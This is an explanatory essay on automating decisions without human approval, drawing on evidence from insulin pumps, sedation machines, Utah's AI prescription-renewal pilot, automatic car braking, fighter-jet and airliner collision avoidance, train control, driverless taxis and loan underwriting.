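An alarm helps only if the patient wears the sensor and responds. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring and Intensive Treatment of Type 1 Diabetes* (Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation study group, 2008) describes a randomised trial of 322 adults and children. Those aged 25 or over improved clearly with a continuous monitor, but children and younger adults did not. This is probably because 83% of the older group wore the sensor at least six days a week, compared with 30% of those aged 15 to 24.

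The problem is worse at night. Buckingham, Block and colleagues (2005) found in *Response to Nocturnal Alarms Using a Real-Time Glucose Sensor* that young people woke to only 29% of individual alarms.

The first action insulin pumps took automatically was to stop delivering insulin. Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, randomised 247 patients for three months. All of them had a pump and a glucose sensor, and half had a pump that could stop insulin by itself when glucose fell too low. In that half, low glucose at night, measured by both depth and duration, was 37.5% lower than in the comparison group, and average glucose did not rise. Four patients had severe lows, all in the comparison group.

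It made sense to automate stopping insulin before automating dosing. If a wrong sensor reading stops the pump for two hours, glucose drifts up and the patient can correct it later, but if it triggers a large dose, the patient may not wake up. Because a dosing error can do much more harm, the machine has to be more accurate before it should dose without approval.

Hybrid closed loops crossed that line. The system in the best-known trial repeats a short cycle every five minutes:

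1. The sensor sends a glucose reading to the pump.
2. The pump predicts glucose half an hour ahead.
3. It lowers the background dose if the prediction is too low, stops it if the prediction is below 70 mg/dL, and raises it if the prediction is above 160.
4. If the prediction is above 180, it can also give a correction, at most once an hour, of 60% of the calculated dose.

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, the pump predicts a level of 210 mg/dL, and the target is 110. The full correction is 100 ÷ 50 = 2 units, so the pump gives 60% of that, or 1.2 units. Holding back the other 0.8 units limits the harm if the prediction is wrong.

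*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) compared 112 patients using this system with 56 using an ordinary pump and a sensor. The closed-loop group's time in the healthy range, 70 to 180 mg/dL, rose from 61% to 71%, while the comparison group's stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Time below 70 mg/dL also fell slightly. No patient in either group had severe low blood sugar, but one in the closed-loop group had ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin.

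This is some of the best evidence that automatic execution itself can help, because both groups had a sensor and a pump. The comparison patients could see the same kind of readings and could have adjusted their insulin every five minutes, but nobody can keep that up for six months, especially at night.

Some patients, tired of waiting for manufacturers, wrote their own automated dosing software and shared it for free. *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of it in 97 children and adults, and time in range was 14 percentage points higher than with an ordinary pump and sensor. The people who gave up approving each dose were also the people a mistake would harm, which is rare among the cases so far. They also saved their own attention and sleep.

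The remaining human job is to tell the pump about meals, because insulin acts slowly. The computer is fast enough, but insulin delivered under the skin takes an hour or more to work fully, and food raises glucose sooner than that. A dose given after the sensor detects a meal is therefore late, whereas the patient knows about the meal before eating.

Petrovski, Campbell and colleagues (2023) measured how much that knowledge helps in a trial of 34 adolescents who all used the same automated pump. Half counted the carbohydrates in each meal, and half chose from a few preset meal sizes. Time in range was 80% with counting and 73.5% without, though many patients would be glad to reach 73.5%.

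Other trials removed the need to enter meals. In *Fully Closed-Loop Glucose Control Compared With Insulin Pump Therapy* (2023), Boughton, Hartnell and colleagues studied 26 adults with type 1 diabetes whose glucose was poorly controlled. Their glucose was in the target range 50% of the time with full automation, and 36% with their usual pump and a sensor. Daly, Boughton and colleagues (2023) ran a similar trial in 26 adults with type 2 diabetes, most of whom still make some insulin. Time in range was 66% with the automatic system and 32% with their usual treatment.

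Both trials were small, took place at a single centre and lasted eight weeks in each arm. They don't show that full automation works better than a hybrid system used carefully, and 50% is well below the 71% in the 2019 trial, though the 2019 patients started from a much better position. Full automation looks most useful for people who often forget to enter meals, the step that a hybrid system leaves to them.

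### Sedasys

Success in trials doesn't guarantee that a machine will take over the task. Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys machine gave the sedative propofol during colonoscopies and similar examinations. It tracked the patient's oxygen, breathing and heart rate, and periodically prompted the patient to squeeze a handset. If the patient stopped responding or oxygen fell, the machine automatically reduced or stopped the drug. The clinical team chose the starting dose and decided on any increase. As with the first insulin pumps, the designers automated dose reductions, which were safer than increases.

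*Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation for Upper Endoscopy and Colonoscopy* (Pambianco, Vargo and colleagues, 2011) randomised 1,000 adults to a computer-assisted sedation machine or to the usual sedatives from a doctor and nurse. Patients on the machine had less oxygen loss and recovered faster. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected the machine in 2010 but approved it in 2013. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in 2016 because few hospitals had bought it.

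The machine was supposed to save money. Press reports put it at about $150 per procedure, against as much as $2,000 for an anaesthetist. But anaesthetists had objected strongly, and the FDA approved it only for light to moderate sedation of fairly healthy adults, with an anaesthesia professional immediately available. Hospitals still had to pay that professional's salary, so in the earlier inequality the machine took over the work but left much of c in place.

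The sedation was also lighter than many American doctors and patients expected from propofol, and the machine couldn't deepen it at will as an anaesthetist could. Payment may have mattered too. Insurers often paid the anaesthetist's bill separately, so a hospital would pay for the machine while the insurer kept much of the saving.

Sedasys failed mainly because the version that reached the market replaced too little of an anaesthetist's work. Professional resistance, the popular explanation, probably did shape the conditions Sedasys faced, but it doesn't fully explain the failure, because anaesthetists couldn't stop a hospital from buying an approved machine.

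### Utah's prescription renewals

In 2026 Utah began testing whether an AI could renew prescriptions. The system comes from Doctronic, a company founded in 2023, and the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy waived the rules that would have prevented the system from prescribing. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) listed the aims as better access, lower costs and fewer missed doses.

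A renewal works like this:

1. The patient pays a $4 fee (a figure from Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026)), proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system compares the photograph with pharmacy records. If they show a newer prescription, such as a different dose, a doctor takes over.
3. The AI asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health.
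4. It either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

The AI can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three stages.

| Stage | Patients | What the doctor does | If the doctor does nothing |
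|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | No renewal |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Reviews every renewal afterwards | The renewal goes ahead |
| 3 | All later patients | Reviews 5–10% of renewals each month | The renewal goes ahead |

The hand-over comes between the first and second stages. Doctronic has described a quicker reduction in review than the contract does. In *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* (Nolan, 2026), its co-founder Adam Oskowitz said that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine and then a random 10%. Doctors would check more renewals before the hand-over than the contract requires, but nine in ten would get no review as soon as doctors stopped approving them in advance. The state's account in April matched the contract, with a doctor reviewing each second-stage renewal soon after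 it was made.

The number of reviews matters because serious errors are probably rare. If the AI makes one serious error in every 1,000 renewals and each patient renews once, 250 reviews would contain no serious errors 78% of the time, and all 1,250 reviews in the first two stages would contain none 29% of the time. The next 10,000 renewals would contain ten serious errors on average, and reviewing a 10% sample would find about one of them, after the patient had collected the drug.

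#### First results

Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the AI's decisions in the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The first reviewer agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew. When the first reviewer wanted more information, a second looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. Reviewers thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them.

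The AI recommended 72 of every 100 requests. The first doctor accepted about 66 of these, the second accepted another four, and about two remained in doubt. Roughly nine of the 28 requests the AI did not recommend could have been approved.

The 97% figure is biased upward because a second opinion could only raise it. No one reports having a second doctor check the renewals that the first had approved. But if the second doctors were right, first-stage review delayed about two good renewals for every doubtful one it caught. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, notes that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

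Agreement is also weaker evidence because the doctors judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered instead of examining the patients themselves. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the AI and the doctor could agree and both be wrong.

About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit yet. Outside testers had found weaknesses when they tried to mislead the system. The contract doesn't provide for a randomised comparison with ordinary renewals, so even good results won't show whether the AI caused patients to miss fewer doses.

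#### The medical board's objection

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that each refill requires a fresh decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who refill without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) adds that doctors use an expiring prescription to bring patients in and check on other problems. The American College of Physicians objected specifically to renewals that a doctor does not review when they are made.

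The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. It also noted that the board's role was advisory. The reply answered the objection to the first stage, but the board was mostly worried about the later stages. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

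The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) gave a better answer in a memo of 6 May, which compared the AI with how refills are handled in practice. A covering doctor often works through a queue of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's permission. If the doctor's approval is often a formality, replacing it loses less than the board supposed.

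But the memo conceded that the comparison had limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine one. The pilot also treats long-term illness, where missing records do the most harm. The office proposed encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their full medical records. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list and adding questions about bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner. The slides for the board later listed one drug as removed.

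#### Malpractice cover

Doctronic told Nolan that it had malpractice insurance covering the AI, which would hold the system to the same legal standards as a doctor. But according to the May memo, its terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient renewing one drug a month would pay $24 in six months, so the cap would be $200.

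Liability insurance normally pays only when the insured company is liable, so a valid disclaimer would have made the policy nearly worthless to patients. The office asked Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and to lift the cap for renewals in the pilot. The state's slides list updated terms "to clarify liability" among the changes to the pilot.

The contract left patients' right to sue intact from the start, but under it Utah won't discipline a doctor for being the named prescriber on a renewal if the doctor relied on the AI and had no contact with the patient. After the first stage, a renewal still carries a doctor's name, although the doctor may never have seen it.

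#### Has the second stage begun?

Seven months after the January launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first stage, in which no renewal went through until a doctor approved it. By the inaction test, the pilot was therefore still decision support, although early headlines had said the AI was prescribing with no doctor required. The contract's first twelve months ended in October 2026, and it can be extended once, by up to a year.

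Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026) reported on 6 October that Utah had approved three more pilots, with other companies, that could eventually run without human review. One lets an AI from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne creams, choosing only from treatments approved in advance. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the same three steps on a smaller scale: a doctor approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients, reviews those for the next 500 within a day or so, and then checks a weekly sample.

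Utah can waive only its own rules, and federal law determines whether such a system is a medical device. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewals pilot, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Starting with an acne cream is cautious, since a wrong choice usually causes little harm and the patient can stop using it.

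## Crash and rescue records: from warnings to automatic braking and recovery

Young people with diabetes slept through most of their glucose alarms. A driver is awake but has much less time to respond to a warning. Some systems warn of a collision and others act to prevent it, so crash records can help show how much automatic action adds to a warning.

At 100 km/h a car travels 27.8 metres a second, so a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers about 42 metres before braking. Braking hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, takes another 27.8² ÷ (2 × 8) = 48 metres, so the car needs about 90 metres to stop.

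Suppose a warning sounds when stopped traffic is 70 metres ahead. The driver starts to brake with 28 metres left and hits the traffic at about 64 km/h. If a computer brakes after 0.3 seconds instead, the car travels only 8 metres before braking and stops about 13 metres short of the traffic.

The warning would have to sound at least 90 metres from the traffic for the driver to stop in time. At that distance many drivers are already about to brake or change lanes, so the warning is often unnecessary, and drivers who hear too many of these learn to ignore them. An automatic brake can wait until the traffic is about 57 metres away, when a collision is more certain, so a system that acts can interrupt people less than one that warns.

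### Warning or braking in cars

In 2003 Honda began selling a car in Japan that could brake by itself before a crash. Over the next decade many carmakers offered a crash warning, with or without automatic braking, as an optional extra. In all these cars the driver still did all the ordinary driving.

The best-known comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) used police reports from 22 states for 2010–2014 to compare cars that had these optional systems with the same models without them. The study also covered a low-speed system, standard on two Volvo models, that worked only up to 19 mph (about 30 km/h) and braked without warning the driver.

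| System | Hitting the vehicle ahead | Hitting it and causing injury | Being hit from behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning alone | −27% | −20% | −13% |
| Low-speed braking, no warning | −43% | −45% | −12% |
| Warning plus braking | −50% | −56% | +20% |

Of every 100 rear-end crashes, 73 would still happen with a warning alone, and 50 with a warning and automatic braking. Automatic braking prevented about a third of all crashes, and 45% of injury crashes, that warnings alone didn't prevent. These figures are approximate because the two systems were on different vehicle models.

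Cars with the system are hit from behind more often, probably because their sudden braking surprises the driver behind. If a car is normally as likely to be hit as to hit someone else, 100 crashes of each kind would become 120 and 50. The system would still be worth having, but total crashes would fall by 15%, from 200 to 170, rather than by 50%.

Large trucks are an exception. *Effectiveness of front crash prevention systems* found that on motorways, warnings alone cut the rate at which trucks ran into other vehicles by 44%, and automatic braking cut it by 41%. Professional drivers may respond to warnings more reliably than other drivers, especially if their employer can see the alerts. Owners can also add some warning systems to existing trucks, so warnings can reach the fleet sooner than automatic braking.

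Later research on passenger vehicles found that the benefit depends on the type of vehicle ahead. *Are front crash prevention systems less effective at preventing rear-end crashes* (Cicchino and Kidd, 2024) examined more than 160,000 crashes. Warning and automatic braking together cut the crash rate by 53% when the vehicle ahead was another passenger vehicle, 41% when it was a motorcycle and 38% when it was a medium or heavy truck.

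#### How reliable are the crash figures?

People who pay extra for a safety system may be more careful than those who don't. Cicchino adjusted for other influences on crash risk, but police and insurance records don't measure caution. Cars with a warning alone were hit from behind 13% less often, which could be a sign of this problem, although drivers who get a warning may also brake earlier and more gently. The Volvo comparison doesn't depend on who chose to buy the system, but Volvo buyers may differ from people who buy other luxury cars.

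The estimates also depend on which vehicles researchers include. IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) first estimated that automatic braking reduced these crashes by about 40%. The estimate rose to 50% after another carmaker supplied information and some states added a year of data.

Researchers often correct for how much people drive by dividing the number of crashes in which vehicles hit the one ahead by the number in which they are hit from behind. This ratio overstates the benefit of automatic braking if braking also causes more crashes from behind. If automatic braking halves the first number but raises the second by 20%, the ratio falls to 0.50 ÷ 1.20 = 0.42 of its original value, and a true reduction of 50% looks like 58%. *Effects of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on rear-end crashes* (2023), a study of pickup trucks,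 used this ratio but also calculated crashes per registered vehicle, which avoids this error.

Changes in the fleet make the original comparison hard to repeat. Almost all new American cars now have automatic braking, so few new models have only a warning, and cars without either system are increasingly old. The vehicle behind is also more likely to brake by itself, so the 20% increase in being struck from behind may have shrunk since 2014.

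Near misses seldom reach police files. Nobody reports a crash when a car brakes in time, or when it brakes for a shadow and nobody hits it. Crash records can therefore show whether automatic braking reduces crashes overall, but not how often it brakes for no reason.

### The American braking mandate

Automatic braking became common before any law required it. In 2016, twenty carmakers promised American regulators and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that they would make it standard by September 2022. In 2021, Congress told the Department of Transportation to set minimum standards for crash-avoidance technology.

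*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes the resulting rule, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in May 2024. From September 2029, new cars and light trucks must have both a warning and automatic braking. They must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, brake automatically at up to 90 mph, and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimates that the rule would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year.

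Carmakers objected that the rule would frustrate drivers and raise prices without improving safety much. Their trade association sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline to September 2031. In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA explains that 2025 models still struggled at high speed and in low light, and asks the public for evidence on unnecessary braking. Despite the word "Extends" in the title, the 2029 deadline stands until the agency issues a final rule. A safety group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) called the change "an unnecessary delay".

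Both sides accept that cars should brake without the driver's approval, but they disagree about how well the brakes must perform. Delay matters most at high speed, where the radar and cameras must also identify danger from further away, so mistakes are harder to avoid.

### Fighter aircraft

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they lose their sense of which way is up, concentrate too hard on a target, or pass out when a tight turn drains blood from the brain. According to DefenceTalk, the US Air Force had 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, and 24 people died.

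A warning can't help an unconscious pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a training flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice called "altitude, altitude", and the instructor shouted "two recover" three times over the radio. Around the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

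Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path from its position and motion and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, the system prompts the pilot. If the pilot doesn't respond, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control. The pilot can override it.

Engineers at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) had the system working by the early 1990s, but it didn't enter service until 2014. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, reports that the Air Force halted the programme because of a misleading analysis of accidents. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis hadn't accounted for flying hours. After adding them, Mapes concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because the pilot reacted too slowly or couldn't react at all. Mapes estimated that each dollar spent on the system would save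 $65 worth of aircraft.

#### Staying out of the pilot's way

Engineers gave the system three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Not interfering ranks above preventing collisions because fighter pilots deliberately fly low and dive at targets, and a pilot who finds the system a nuisance may turn it off and lose its protection.

The solution was to intervene as late as possible, and then forcefully. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) notes that researchers agree that an intervention pilots won't consider a nuisance is "timely and aggressive". The Arizona dive shows why waiting for a person is difficult. The student was losing more than 900 feet per second, so a warning that allowed two seconds for a response would have had to sound at least 1,800 feet above the point where the automatic recovery began.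 A warning set that early would also sound on many ordinary low flights when nothing was wrong.

In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. These results are important because a mistaken 5 g pull close to the ground has a very large L in the earlier inequality.

#### Counting the pilots saved

On its *Auto GCAS* page, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. AFRL gives an earlier count of 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the latest rescue in July 2020. The Air Force originally expected the system to save ten lives over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet.

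Counting an event as a "save" requires judging what the pilot would otherwise have done. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves in the F-22, while Lockheed Martin counts one. The F-22's simpler version of the system uses a fixed minimum altitude, which makes events harder to interpret.

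In one disputed case in 2016, the system only warned a disoriented F-22 pilot, who recovered manually. The alert came at 1,540 feet above the sea, while the aircraft was falling at 9,400 feet a minute. At that rate the pilot had about ten seconds, which was enough for someone who was conscious. Warnings save some pilots, but automatic recovery can also save those who can't respond.

A fall in the accident rate would be stronger evidence than a list of saves, because nobody would have to guess what might have happened. AFRL's Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot, says the system has "essentially solved" ground collisions for the Air Force F-16s that first received it. The F-35 got it in 2019, and the US Navy is about to start installing it on two of its aircraft types, according to Aviation Week.

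Preventing collisions between fighters has proved harder than preventing crashes into the ground. An aircraft can avoid terrain using only its own map because the terrain doesn't move, but to avoid another fighter it needs to know what that fighter is doing. AFRL successfully tested a combined system for ground and air collisions in 2017, but couldn't put it into service because the aircraft lacked a suitable encrypted radio link for sharing their positions.

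### Airliners

Airliners have carried ground-proximity warnings since 1974. Kaliardos and Hansman (1999), in *Semi-Structured Decision Processes*, explain that the system estimated the terrain ahead mainly from the height of the ground directly below. It could therefore miss a cliff or give a false alarm over a harmless hill. Early versions gave so many false alarms that some pilots ignored or disabled them, and some of those flights crashed. A computer that pulled up at every warning would have prevented some of those crashes but also made many sudden, unnecessary climbs with passengers on board.

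To prevent collisions between aircraft, airlines adopted the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which the United States required on larger airliners from the end of 1993. Each aircraft's TCAS contacts the radio transponders on nearby aircraft and estimates when each will be closest. If two aircraft are in danger of colliding, their systems coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend.

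TCAS usually gives this instruction 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and its designers allowed pilots five seconds to respond. Pilot reaction time was therefore a much weaker reason for airlines to automate the response than it was in a diving F-16. Crews had also learned from false alarms to be careful about automatic instructions, and a pilot might see something the computer couldn't detect, such as an aircraft without a working transponder.

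Responsibility was another obstacle. Kaliardos and Hansman describe the argument that a crew responsible for the flight must also have authority over the controls. Manufacturers disagreed about how far to take this. The Airbus A320's computers stop a pilot from exceeding certain limits, while the Boeing 777 makes the controls harder to move but lets a pilot who applies enough force continue. The inaction test can't distinguish these designs, because they differ in what happens when the pilot and the computer oppose each other.

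In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a third approach on a modified F-16. Their system blends the pilot's command with a safe backup manoeuvre, giving the backup more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. For example, in a simple weighted average, if the pilot commands 6 g and the backup, with a weight of 0.4, commands 1 g, the aircraft would pull 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4 g. The aircraft stayed within its limits in all 14 test scenarios, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

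#### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo jet were approaching each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on both aircraft, instructed the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller's instruction and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended until they collided. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

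The controller didn't know what TCAS had advised, and the TCAS advice was generated without using the controller's instructions. German investigators also found that the rules on which instruction to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory. If both crews had followed TCAS, they would have passed safely. Advice from two sources can be worse than advice from either alone, because each crew may reasonably follow a different source and their manoeuvres may conflict.

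International rules now make clear that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would be unsafe. The system still only advises, but the rules leave pilots very little else to decide. Their main job is to carry out the manoeuvre promptly and accurately.

In 2009 European regulators approved a function on the Airbus A380 that lets the autopilot fly the TCAS manoeuvre, and Airbus then offered it on other models. If the autopilot is on, the aircraft follows the TCAS instruction to climb or descend unless the crew disconnects the autopilot and flies by hand. This reduces the risk that a startled pilot will respond late, pull too hard or go the wrong way. It might have prevented the Überlingen collision, although a crew that trusted the controller could have disconnected the autopilot.

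On many airliners, the pilot still has to perform the manoeuvre. Helicopter researchers are also testing automatic responses, and Aerospace America describes flights in which software took control of one helicopter as another flew towards it.

### American railways

A train can't steer and may need more than a mile to stop, so automatic braking seems an obvious precaution. From the 1920s, some American lines had equipment to stop trains automatically, but most relied on the driver to obey the signals. Federal accident investigators began recommending wider use of automatic control after a head-on collision in Connecticut in 1969.

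In the modern version, positive train control, a computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position and receives signals and speed limits by radio. It calculates the train's stopping distance, warns the driver if the train is going too fast, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond in time. The system can prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, and trains entering track where people are working.

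For decades the Federal Railroad Administration concluded that the safety benefits would not cover the cost. Here the computer checks the driver, so in the earlier inequality p is the driver's error rate and c is the cost of the computer. Serious errors were rare, so p was low. But c was high because railways had to equip thousands of locomotives and tens of thousands of miles of track. Their systems also had to work together, because one company's trains often run on another's lines.

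On 12 September 2008, a commuter train whose driver had been sending text messages passed a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. About a month later, Congress required positive train control on many main lines, with a deadline of 2015.

In 2010 the railway agency estimated that the system required by law would cost roughly $20 for every dollar of safety benefit, while Mapes had expected each dollar spent on Auto GCAS to save $65. The railways had to build a network, whereas Auto GCAS could use computers and controls the fighters already had, and each accident it prevented saved an expensive aircraft.

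Congress extended the deadline, and the railways finished the work in December 2020. In the meantime, an Amtrak train entered a 50 mph curve in Philadelphia at 106 mph in 2015 and derailed, killing eight people. Positive train control would have slowed it. Such cases are a strong public argument for the system, but one preventable accident doesn't show that the benefits exceed the costs. Congress had decided that such deaths were unacceptable even if preventing them cost more than the usual cost-benefit calculation would justify.

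### Driverless taxis

Emergency braking, Auto GCAS and positive train control all leave a person in charge and use the computer as a backup. Driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed for long periods reverse these roles, so the computer drives and the person has to notice its mistakes. People are much worse than computers at watching for something that rarely happens, as Bainbridge warned.

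Google began developing self-driving cars in 2009 and initially considered selling a motorway system that drivers would have to supervise. Around 2013 it let employees who promised to keep watching the road try a version on their commutes. Cameras in the cars recorded people using their phones, putting on make-up and, in one case, sleeping. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, said in 2017 that drivers who had stopped paying attention lacked the awareness to take over safely.

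Google therefore dropped the motorway system and concentrated on cars that would never need the passenger to take over. Chris Urmson, who led the project, also doubted that better driver assistance would gradually become full automation, and in 2015 compared the idea to learning to fly by practising jumping. A driverless taxi must handle a difficult situation itself or stop safely, whereas an assistance system can hand it to the driver. The taxi's designers must therefore solve the rare cases before they can sell the product.

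Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in 2020, after years in which its trained test drivers sat behind the wheel and took over when necessary. The technology therefore went through a stage of human supervision, but customers never had to approve or supervise the driving.

There was also a commercial reason to do so, since a taxi company saves a driver's wages only if it can remove the driver. The employees' behaviour is good evidence that supervision was unreliable in that system, though it came from a small trial within the company. Crash records can't show whether selling the motorway system would have been more dangerous than waiting, because Google never sold it.

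## Administrative records: automatic decisions on loans, benefits, claims and rents

Lenders, benefits offices and insurers can usually take days over a decision, while a driver has a second or two to brake. The loss from delay, d in the earlier inequality, is therefore small, so the need for speed can't explain much of the automation here. Many of these organisations removed human approval, or kept it only as a formality, mainly because staff time is expensive.

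They also differ in who pays for mistakes. A lender that approves a bad loan loses its own money. When a benefits office demands money that nobody owes, or an insurer refuses a bill it should pay, someone else bears the loss and the organisation may gain.

The evidence is lopsided. Much of what is public about loans comes from lenders and their software suppliers, while most of what is public about benefits, claims and rents comes from inquiries, audits and lawsuits.

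### Mortgages and car loans

An underwriter decides whether a loan is safe enough to make. Credit scores, which use a person's borrowing record to estimate how likely they are to repay, first helped underwriters with smaller loans. Lenders used them for some consumer credit for several decades before they became common in mortgages, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in *Perspectives on Credit Scoring and Fair Mortgage Lending*. The underwriter still made the decision. In 2023, however, the European Union's highest court ruled that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

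In 1995 Freddie Mac introduced Loan Prospector, and its rival Fannie Mae soon followed with Desktop Underwriter. Both companies buy mortgages from lenders, so a lender wants to know in advance whether they will buy a loan. The lender entered the application, and the software estimated the risk from the borrower's credit record and details such as the down payment and monthly debts. If the risk was low enough, the software accepted the loan. Otherwise it referred the application to a human underwriter.

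For accepted loans, the computer's assessment of the borrower's credit no longer needed an underwriter's approval, though staff still checked documents and completed the loan. By 2002, such systems handled about two-thirds of American home mortgages, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006).

*Lenders reap tech paybacks* (Inman News, 2002) reported that retail lenders that ran the software when the customer applied saved about $1,300 per loan. The figure comes from a survey by Fannie Mae, which had its own system to promote, but even half that saving would be a strong reason to automate.

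The software also changed who could borrow. Under manual underwriting, one serious blemish often ruled an applicant out, whatever their strengths. A statistical model could weigh a missed payment against a large deposit. *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (Gates, Perry and Zorn, 2002) found that Loan Prospector predicted defaults more accurately than human underwriters, and that this let lenders approve more people, especially from groups they had served poorly. Inside Mortgage Finance called the system "more predictive and less discriminatory" than the traditional process.

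Suppose a lender can tolerate ten defaults and approves applicants in order from safest to riskiest. The more accurate its ranking, the more people it can approve before it reaches the tenth default.

However, Gates and Zorn worked for Freddie Mac, as did Waldron, who wrote *Automated Underwriting* (2003) with them. That paper called such systems "a tool of choice" in mortgage lending. The 2002 results also predate the collapse in house prices later that decade, which was a much harder test of any default model.

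#### A randomised test

Car loans provide better evidence. In the working paper *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) randomly assigned 140,000 applications to either human or fully automated underwriting. The loans underwritten by machine earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often. If 100 of every 1,000 loans defaulted under human underwriting, about 93 would default under automated underwriting.

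In this experiment, people and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that human performance fell sharply on riskier and more complex loans, while the machine's stayed fairly steady. The gap was widest where underwriters' interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. These results count against the earlier theory, which suggested that a firm should automate routine cases and keep people for the unusual ones. Sending hard cases to a person makes sense only if the person is better at them, which a lender has to test.

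The profit figure measures the lender's gain, some of which came from borrowers paying higher interest rates. Indarte (2021), in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, also asked whether the results apply elsewhere. The experiment had no third group in which a person approved the machine's recommendation, so it can't show what approval would have added.

### Robodebt

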